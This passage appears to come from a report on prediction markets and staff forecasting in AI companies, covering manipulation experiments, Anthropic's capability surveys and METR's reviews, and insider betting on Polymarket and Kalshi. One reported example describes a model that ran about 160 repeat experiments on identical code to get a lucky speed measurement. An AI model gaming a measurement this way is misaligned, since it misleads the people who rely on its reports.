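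Deck and colleagues found that the unfilled offers to buy and sell contained useful information. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the offers, and the most successful forecasters watched the balance of unfilled offers instead of the price. An automated market maker has no unfilled offers, so a company that used one would lose this information. It could still look for unusually heavy trading, since volume in the experiment rose from about 16 trades per period to 26 when a manipulator was active. Only one session included both manipulators and eight ordinary traders, so the experiment shows that manipulation can work, but not how often.

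Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested real markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money that they could convert into charitable donations. They chose 817 questions, many about AI, and randomly raised each market's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5, or left it alone. Each price change cost at most 200 units of play money, worth $2. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets would have closed.

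| Time after the bets | Remaining gap | Share of the push that other traders undid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. Over the same period, they undid 47% on questions that the forecasting site Metaculus also covered and 23% on other questions, although that difference could be due to chance. Traders who could compare the price with an outside estimate presumably had less reason to treat the price as evidence.

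The results were similar in a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi spent an average of $15.72 to move each price by 4 points, and the effect was still visible six days later.

An older experiment by the economist Colin Camerer found the opposite. Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled them before the race, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that racegoers broadly agreed about what the odds should be because horse races happen so often. Agreement mattered in their simulations, where 11 traders with widely different beliefs undid only about 40% of a push on the price, and traders who took the price itself as their new belief undid none of it.

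### Who can push back

The results depended mainly on whether other traders could tell that someone was manipulating the price, and whether they had the money and knowledge to trade against it. In the 2006 experiment, everyone knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price, and the honest traders collectively knew the answer. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, traders could not tell when a manipulator was active or which way the manipulator would push. Each trader had a quarter of the manipulator's cash and one unreliable clue. On Manifold, traders could easily afford to reverse a $2 bet, but a 5-point move looked like ordinary trading, and few would have been sure of the right price.

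No experiment changed one of these conditions while holding the others constant. The manipulators' pay also differed, because those in the earlier laboratory studies bore their own trading losses. It is therefore hard to say which condition matters most.

Inside an AI company, colleagues can often guess which way a manager wants to push the price, because they know who wants the model released. The organiser can make this easier by giving everyone the same number of tokens and publishing the combined trades of people with a stake in the release. But only a few people may know enough to trade against the manager, and those who do may not want to bet against someone who decides their promotions.

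Employees who suspect manipulation can make a market less useful even when nobody is manipulating it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that participants acting as managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion alone also led them to choose worse policies when there was no manipulation. An executive who dislikes a high risk estimate could therefore reduce its influence just by suggesting that someone had rigged the market.

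### Bets that pay when something goes wrong

An employee may also be able to change the event itself. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models traders who disagree about an event, such as whether a project will finish on time, and who can each work to make it more or less likely. Traders work toward the outcome they bet on, so some of their effort cancels out and is wasted. Google's insiders leaned optimistic, so their bets would have given them a small extra reason to meet their deadlines.

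In the model, a trader keeps working until the cost of a little more effort equals:

(trader's probability − market price) / trader's aversion to risk

A negative result means that the trader works to prevent the event. Cautious traders have less reason to interfere because they make smaller bets. Suppose two equally cautious engineers put the chance of a security incident at 30% and 5% after allowing for each other's efforts. The market price in this model is the geometric average of their odds, which gives a probability of 13.1%. The engineer at 30% bets on an incident and is 16.9 points from the price, while her colleague is 8.1 points from it, so she works harder to cause an incident than he does to prevent one.

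Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that whenever two equally cautious traders set a price below 50%, their combined efforts make the event more likely, though never enough to push the price above 50%. In their model, a market on a rare disaster therefore slightly raises its probability. The model assumes that causing an event is as hard on a trader as preventing it, but in a company, preventing incidents is part of an engineer's job and causing one could end her career. They left it to later researchers to measure how much people actually interfere.

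The size of the temptation depends on how the company pays for forecasts. Suppose the engineer who puts the probability at 30% could either fix the flaw completely or make sure someone exploits it. The table shows her earnings in tokens under three payment rules, assuming her forecast honestly reflects what she plans to do. The automated market maker opens at 5% with b = 100, as in the first section, and the Brier payment is 100 tokens minus 100 times her score.

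| Payment rule | She forecasts 30% and does nothing else | She fixes the flaw and forecasts 0% | She causes the incident and forecasts 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated market maker | 32 on average | 5 | Up to 300 |
| Brier payment | 79 on average | 100 | 100 |
| Brier payment, plus 100 if there is no incident | 149 on average | 200 | 100 |

The automated market maker rewards the trader for improving on the opening price. That price already implied that an incident was unlikely, so she earns much more by causing one than by preventing one. The Brier payment rewards her for making either outcome certain. Adding a 100-token bonus if there is no incident makes prevention her best choice, and she still has an incentive to forecast honestly because the bonus doesn't depend on her forecast.

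Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a payment rule "principal-aligned" if nobody can gain from it by harming the organisation that pays. They identify which proper scoring rules are principal-aligned and prove that the worst-case cost of using them grows with the number of participants. In the example, the market maker can lose at most about 300 tokens however many people trade. The bonus costs 100 tokens per forecaster whenever nothing goes wrong, which is 300 tokens for three engineers and 10,000 for a hundred employees.

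If a token is worth $1, even $10,000 is small compared with the $20 million incident in the earlier example. Few engineers would risk their jobs for the $300 they could earn by causing an incident. The incentive probably matters more for small omissions that are hard to detect, such as putting off a patch until next week.

The bonus also gives forecasters who might discover a breach, or who decide whether it was reportable, a reason to keep quiet, because it pays out when nobody records an incident. Asking whether a review will find a serious flaw, as the section on Google suggested, avoids much of this problem. An engineer who has bet that the review will find one gains by telling the reviewers about a flaw she has seen. She could plant a flaw instead, but that would be much riskier than pointing out a real one.

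## Anthropic's staff surveys on dangerous capabilities

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and it had no known right answer to check their estimates against, as experimenters do in a laboratory market. This is the best-documented case of an AI company basing a judgment about catastrophic risk on its staff's estimates. The survey was a small forecasting pool without scores, and it informed the decision of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who acted as the designated odds-setter.

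### Why Anthropic turned to a survey

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. One danger it covers is a feedback loop in which AI models speed up the development of better models. Anthropic wants to notice such a loop early, before progress becomes extremely fast.

Anthropic used to test whether a model could accelerate research by giving it automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them was unlikely to speed up real research much. In one task, the model tries to make language model training run faster. Anthropic treated a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports speed-ups of 34-fold for Opus 4.6 and 52-fold for Mythos Preview. Passing such tasks did not show that a model could accelerate real research,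 because a researcher also has to choose problems and notice when a result is wrong. Once the models passed nearly everything, the tests could no longer show that a large acceleration was unlikely.

Anthropic reasoned that if a model couldn't easily do the most junior research job, it couldn't automate AI research as a whole. It therefore asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields in which sudden progress would be dangerous.

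This question has a three-month deadline, like an ordinary forecasting question, but it is hard to resolve because somebody would have to build the better tools, put the model in a junior researcher's job and judge the result. Anthropic does not appear to have gone back in May to score the February answers.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The fullest account of the survey is in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and summaries of what happened afterwards.

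The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and 11 of the 16 participants chose it. Anthropic then messaged the other five directly. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly answered the question. METR thought the accurate summary was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct its report.

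The lowest option was far too broad. The three engineers in the first section, whose estimates ranged from 2% to 30%, would all have chosen it. The published result would have been the same whether all fifteen respondents meant 1% or 45%. An estimate of 1% would have given Anthropic good reason to call the risk very low, while 45% is nearly even odds.

Anthropic had a sensible reason to follow up, because people do misread questions. But it contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct only one kind of mistake. Suppose five of the sixteen really think the chance is 50% or more, but two of them misread the question and tick the lowest box. Two of the other eleven make the opposite mistake and tick a higher one. The survey then shows five high answers, which is the correct number. Following up with only those five people reduces the count to three. Following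 up with all sixteen would have kept it at five.

The messages also removed any anonymity. METR noted that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. Prendergast's "yes men" theory predicts this when a worker has learned which answer the boss expects. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five people hard, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

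### What else METR criticised

Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was a main input to the decision on ASL-4, a level at which the company's rules called for stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could have nudged staff to understate the model's abilities, but rated the problem as minor.

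METR also considered 16 responses too few. Suppose one in ten of the company's researchers has seen the model do something that would change their colleagues' minds. A random sample of 16 would include none of them 18% of the time, while a sample of 130 would almost always include at least one. METR also wanted Anthropic to say how long the participants had used the model, because people who have barely used it are poorly placed to judge what it might do with better tools.

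Anthropic argued that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. The most important criticism was that a "no" on full automation doesn't rule out an enormous speed-up in progress. That could still happen if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and other early indicators, such as how quickly algorithms were becoming more efficient. Letting people enter any percentage would be the most useful of these changes for a company that wanted to learn which employees forecast well, because the company could give each person a Brier score if it found a way to resolve the question.

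METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by its own testing and by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use arrives only after a release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model. It also doesn't exist for a model that the company keeps to itself or shares with only a few partners.

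METR (2026) posted the review on 8 May, two months after starting work, under an agreement that let Anthropic remove sensitive information or veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing, and it allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if the review never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review that Anthropic had commissioned under older terms, disclosed that the company still held a veto and had again removed nothing.

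### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026 but did not release to the public. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

Anthropic did not publish figures for the other 13, who presumably gave lower answers. The average could therefore be anywhere from about 17%, if they all meant zero, to about 53%, if they all meant just under 50%.

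This time Anthropic did not follow up with anyone, though it suspected that doing so would lower the numbers, as it had in February. Publishing the unaltered answers was an improvement. But Anthropic used the earlier one-sided follow-up as a reason to discount them, without having tested whether people who gave low answers had also misunderstood.

The respondents' reasons may have been more useful than their numbers. They reported that the model was weak at managing week-long tasks with unclear goals, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. In one of the examples Anthropic published from daily use, a researcher asked the model to make some code run faster. It ran about 160 further experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement.

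Anthropic no longer based its decision mainly on the survey. It said the most significant factor was its experience of using the model every day, in which the model had not seemed close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. This was the Responsible Scaling Officer's own judgment, formed by talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic called the judgment informed but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to outsiders, and said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

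Anthropic polled its staff less about later models. It ran no new survey for Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning that the model was less capable than Mythos Preview and so could not cross a threshold that Mythos Preview had not. That reasoning did not apply to Claude Mythos 5, which was more capable than either. Anthropic cited no survey when it summarised its reasons for placing Mythos 5 below the threshold, relying instead on its staff's daily use of the model, examples of the model's mistakes and several measures of the pace of progress. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before both signed off on it.

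### Whether staff can tell how much AI helps them

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The average answer was about four times. According to METR, this was a Slack poll of 130 people.

People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced software developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expected such a gap, because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.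 Seven people claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable by two or more measures. METR was able to inspect the output of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

The 2025 trial doesn't show how far people misjudge newer models. In a follow-up trial, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thought its estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

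In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned the fourfold figure. Greenblatt first objected that Anthropic had not said what it was measuring. Doing last week's tasks four times as fast is a much smaller gain than being as productive as if everyone at the company thought, wrote and held meetings four times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that the true figure on the more demanding definition was about 1.55. Greenblatt wanted Anthropic to publish the survey question, how long people had spent answering it and what its leaders believed.

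The size of the effect matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI, as a warning sign. Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor, since they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Greenblatt assumed that research progress depends on both labour and computing power, and that better research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs supplying the rest. If AI multiplies researchers' speed by S and computing power stays the same, the overall pace is multiplied by:

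(2/3) × S^0.55 + 1/3

| Assumption | Speed of researchers (S) | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess | 1.55× | 1.2× |
| Kwa's estimate | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| Average answer from Anthropic staff | 4× | 1.8× |
| Speed needed to double the pace | 5.3× | 2× |
| Ten times the staff's answer | 40× | 5.4× |

Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what its staff reported. By Greenblatt's formula, a gain that large would multiply the pace by more than five. Anthropic has not published the model behind its figure, and Greenblatt asked the company to publish it or have outsiders check it. The exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula is also a rough guess, and Greenblatt considered anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible.

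The middle estimate in the table comes from Kwa, a METR researcher, who based it on code output rather than asking people about their productivity. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI had not sped up the other half, their output would have risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than people do, and some of that code may be of little use. Other METR staff disagreed with the estimate.

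These errors bias the results in different directions. If staff overrate AI's help, they will overstate the danger that it automates research, whereas a leading title and a one-sided follow-up will make the survey results understate it. Nobody knows which effect was larger in Anthropic's surveys, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancelled out.

### The official estimate

The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination after Anthropic's experts write up their findings and colleagues comment on them. The officer acts as an odds-setter but states few odds. Anthropic's conclusions instead use phrases such as "very low but not negligible" and "very low, but higher than for previous models". As with the intelligence agencies' written reports, readers can take such phrases to mean very different odds, and nobody can score them afterwards.

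A yes-or-no threshold can hide even more. In the commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Even so, a market on whether the company had crossed the threshold might have traded not far below 50%, although the public version said it had not.

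METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, for which its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used benchmark scores to estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

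Whether this crosses a threshold of doubling the pace through AI depends on how one counts. A pace of 1.9 is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. At the top of METR's interval, the same sum gives 2.4. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

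By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would need to be working nearly four times as fast for AI to have raised the pace to 1.7, and Anthropic's staff had reported about that much in April. This doesn't show that the poll was accurate, because the formula is rough and the staff were using better models by October. But Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the sceptics may have overcorrected for people's tendency to exaggerate.

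METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but the public had to take most of the supporting evidence on trust.

Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In April, Anthropic had argued that the recent jump in its models' abilities could not count against Mythos Preview, partly because any help from AI in building it had come from earlier models. Greenblatt had objected that this was backwards, because if weaker models had sped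 up research, stronger ones should speed it up even more.

A threshold that depends on expectations gives an earlier warning, as Anthropic intended. It also makes the official's forecast harder to dispute, since nobody can yet check it against the outcome. Anthropic could fix this by asking its staff for numerical forecasts. METR's method could supply the answer to a question such as "how fast will our models be improving six months from now, compared with 2024?", although METR warns that the benchmarks are becoming too easy for the newest models.

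Other companies have thresholds that their staff could be asked about in the same way. In 2025 OpenAI set one of its warning levels at the point where a model helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineering assistant would. Google DeepMind set one for models that could do all the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. Researchers at both companies could estimate these things with little effort. METR would like to run the same survey inside several major AI companies, so that differences in the answers reflect differences between the companies rather than in the wording of the questions. Greenblatt would also prefer that outsiders ask the questions.

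### Resignations and open letters

Employees who think the official estimate is too low can resign in protest or sign an open letter. In June 2024, for example, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published a letter asking AI companies to create anonymous channels for raising concerns about risk.

Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that a person is sincere but poor evidence of how large they think the risk is, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% could resign just as someone who puts it at 30% could. People also leave for several reasons at once. Most open letters ask for a policy without stating a probability, so nobody can later score the signatories for accuracy, and colleagues who think the risk is small rarely write a letter to say so.

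Resignations can also change the results of the next survey. Suppose 12 of a company's 16 safety researchers put a risk at 5% and the other four put it at 40%, for an average of 13.75%. If two of those four resign, the average falls to 10%, and if all four do, it falls to 5%. A company that tracked only the average would think its staff had become less worried, although nobody had changed their mind.

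## AI company employees on public betting exchanges

Employees can also bet on information their company has not announced. Polymarket and its main American rival, Kalshi, list questions about when AI companies will release their next models and which company's model will be best. Unlike a resignation or an open letter, a bet pays the employee for being right, and it can be anonymous. AI companies forbid their staff to bet on confidential information, and in 2026 US prosecutors began to treat such bets as crimes.

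### The release of GPT-5.2

In early December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and The Information reported that four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

Polymarket publishes trades under wallet addresses instead of names, so its records show the bets and profits but not who owned the accounts. The suspicion that the owners worked at OpenAI, or knew someone who did, rests on the timing and success of their bets. That is weak evidence, because traders bet nearly $10 million on OpenAI's latest model in a single week, according to The Information, and some were bound to do well by luck.

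Kubinec doubted that anyone close to OpenAI would risk being fired for a few thousand dollars. If losing the job would cost an employee $500,000, even a 1% chance of being caught and fired means an expected loss of $5,000, more than a profit of $3,250 (a quarter of the $13,000). But Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* (2026) quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI had dismissed someone who, in an executive's words to staff, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI didn't disclose the employee's name or trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the trades included the GPT-5.2 bets.

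WIRED also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, traders using 13 wallets with no earlier trades bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, a trader using another new wallet bet that he would return as chief executive and made over $16,000.

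The browser bets look more suspicious than the Altman bet, because the press was already reporting talks about his return. But the number of winning wallets is weak evidence of a leak without the number of new wallets that bet the other way. Thirteen winners would be hard to explain without a leak if only one new wallet had lost, but would look like guessing if twelve had.

### The charges against a Google engineer

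The strongest evidence against any tech employee so far concerns search data. On 27 May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the Justice Department alleges that between October and December 2025 he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket, under the alias "AlphaRaccoon", on questions that could be answered with Google's confidential data, and made about $1.2 million.

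The questions were about Google's "Year in Search", its annual list of popular searches. According to the law firm Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), the government alleges that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to be the year's most-searched person, then switched to the singer d4vd after Google's internal data changed. If prosecutors can prove this, it will be much stronger evidence that he used inside information than a run of winning bets, because a lucky guesser would have had no reason to switch at that moment.

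The case has not reached trial. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes WIRED's account of the motion to dismiss that the engineer's lawyers filed on 2 September. The lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling outside American jurisdiction, and they don't outright deny that he used internal information. No ruling on the motion appears to have been published by early December.

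Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over a bet on an AI model. The law firm Debevoise thinks they could prosecute anyone who bets on a company's confidential information in breach of a duty, and Katten, another firm, lists product plans among the kinds of information that could matter.

### The leak of the 2023 statement on extinction risk

Play-money markets can also leak information. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ten days earlier, someone who knew about the plan had opened three markets on Manifold, a play-money site, about whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

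Traders with no inside knowledge soon pushed the May market down from 50% to 10%. Then people who had seen the statement, or heard about it, began buying. The Center was still collecting signatures and preparing its press release, so it asked the market's creator to delete the market. The creator sold their contracts and asked Manifold to do so, but Manifold replied that it didn't delete markets to protect secrets. Attempts to hide the market and its comments attracted more attention.

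The insiders then posted many jokes in the comments, which convinced some traders that the high price was a joke too. Several insiders also agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying at a low price. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, but the day before the statement was published, still put the chance of publication in May at only 55%. On the last morning, the price was 59% until one signatory, who had waited for the statement to appear on the Center's website, bought it up to 92%. The Center announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

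The market therefore showed more than a week ahead that a statement was probably coming, but its price never reflected how sure the insiders were about the date. The insiders cooperated and could trade repeatedly, so holding the price down was profitable for them, much like the bluffing described in the first section.

### Who gains from the price

An insider's bet can move a public price to reflect secret information within hours, without anyone having to persuade a manager or a journalist. But the exchange rewards the person who breaks confidentiality. An OpenAI employee who took the same information to the company's safety team would earn nothing, and neither would colleagues who kept quiet. The winnings come from other bettors, and a public exchange, unlike many bookmakers, doesn't turn away customers for winning too often.

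The price is also visible to everyone. If the odds of a release jumped, a regulator would learn that a new model was imminent, but so would a rival, who could bring forward its own announcement. This could be worse for safety questions. If the price of a contract on a security breach at an AI company suddenly doubled, attackers would learn that the company probably had a weakness. An internal market can collect the same information while limiting who sees it, although the price could still leak.

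### Few people bet on safety

Most of the money bet goes to questions about releases and rankings. Struct, which tracks trading on Polymarket, gives volumes for individual questions. The Manifold question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* is one of the few about a disaster.

| Question | Trading |
|---|---|
| Will Google release Gemini 3.0 Flash by 15 December 2025? | $2 million, 1,171 traders |
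| Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026? | $1.82 million |
| Will OpenAI announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2027? | $78,000, 504 traders |
| Will AI cause an incident with $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths? | Play money, 70 traders |

The AGI question is only loosely about safety, and OpenAI could settle it by making an announcement. In April 2026 Struct also listed a question on whether the US would enact an AI safety bill before 2027. It had drawn about $6,000 of recent trading, the same as a question on whether Microsoft would have the best model, an outcome traders considered almost impossible. No question about an AI accident or catastrophe appears to have drawn trading comparable to the trading on release dates.

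Secrets about release dates are easier to turn into money than secrets about risk. Suppose an employee with $10,000 knows that her company will release a model this week, and the contract costs 40 cents. If her own buying doesn't move the price, she can turn her money into $25,000 within days, at almost no risk. Now suppose she has instead seen evidence that the chance of a disaster this year is 3%, while the exchange puts it at 1%. This is a far more important secret, but if she sizes her bets by the Kelly rule from the first section, she will stake only about $200. She will have a 97% chance of losing it, and her average profit will be about $400 after a wait of up to a year.

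Questions about AI risk are hard to word precisely. On a Manifold question about an AI system escaping control and causing $100 million of damage in 2026, a trader had to ask whether incidents from before the market opened would count. In a thinly traded market, an insider also can't bet much without moving the price against herself.

### What companies and exchanges forbid

OpenAI prohibits staff from using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Google called the use of confidential information to place bets "a serious breach of our policies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket*. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that the gunmaker Smith & Wesson bars its staff from any bet connected to the company, whereas OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage.

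OpenAI's narrower rule lets employees bet on subjects they have no special knowledge of, but each employee has to judge what counts as special. A safety researcher who thinks a rival's model is likely to cause an accident may be relying partly on what she learned from testing her own company's models. A complete ban is easier to follow, but it prevents bets that could inform the public without revealing a secret. Intelligize also notes that Anthropic has been considering preset plans for employees' share sales after it goes public. Such plans would not cover an employee's bet on a model's release date.

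Kalshi bans insider trading and checks its users' identities. The Associated Press reports in Fortune (2026) that Kalshi caught a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast who had traded about $4,000 on questions about MrBeast's videos with near-perfect success. Kalshi suspended the editor for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal authorities, and his employer fired him. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026.

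Later in 2026 Kalshi announced that it would ask people who bet on sensitive questions to name their employer, and would block trades based on their answers. It also introduced a whistleblower service and a tool that lets employers monitor their staff's bets (Parisi, *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*). These checks should catch employees who bet under their own names, but are much less likely to catch an employee who passes information to a friend. The monitoring tool also shows employers the bets of staff who have done nothing wrong, which could discourage staff from betting against their company even when they rely on public information.

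### What US law says

Prosecutors have brought two kinds of fraud charge, and defendants have argued against both. One is commodities fraud, which requires the bet to be a financial contract covered by the Commodity Exchange Act. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, argues that event contracts are "swaps", a category that includes contracts paying out on an event with potential economic consequences. Spagnuolo's lawyers reply that this reading would make a charity raffle a financial instrument.

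Courts disagree on the wider issue, mostly in cases about whether states can apply their gambling laws to the exchanges. One federal appeals court sided with Kalshi and another ruled against it, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets* (2026). In November a judge in Manhattan decided that sports contracts on the exchange Novig are not swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*).

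The first trial may be that of Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant. Prosecutors say he made more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. By early December 2026 his trial was about to open, but it was still undecided whether his bets were swaps, according to *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026).

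Sidley thinks prosecutors will find it easier to argue that Van Dyke's bets were swaps than that Spagnuolo's were, because Maduro's removal could affect oil prices, while a list of popular searches mainly affects Google. Bets on AI models are probably more like Van Dyke's, because a model's release can affect other companies. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model.

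Prosecutors can charge wire fraud even if the bet is not a swap, but they must show that the employee took something that counts as the company's property. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on advance knowledge of what its homepage would feature. The court held that confidential information is property only if it has commercial value to the business. Spagnuolo's lawyers say the search rankings had none. Google described the rankings as "marketing material", and all employees could see them through a company tool, which may help his defence.

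A release date probably has more commercial value than a homepage feature. An engineer's private belief that a model is dangerous is harder to classify, but the commodities charge could still apply because it doesn't require the information to be property. Both charges depend on the employee misusing the employer's information. A company that invites its staff to bet on its internal market has authorised them to use that information, so this legal theory should not apply to them.

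### Whether insiders should be allowed to bet

Robin Hanson thinks exchanges should welcome insiders. He argues in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) that "you want them trading" because "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions". *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* (Gizmodo, 2026) notes that Polymarket and Kalshi had courted insiders as a source of useful signals.

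Opponents point to the bettors who lose to insiders. Hong cites an estimate by the law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir that traders whose bets won nearly 70% of the time, well above chance, made $143 million on prediction markets. If ordinary bettors conclude that they are paying insiders, they may leave, and insiders will have nobody to trade with. A subsidy could pay the insiders instead, as with Hanson's market maker, but the bettors who lost to the GPT-5.2 accounts had not agreed to subsidize anyone.

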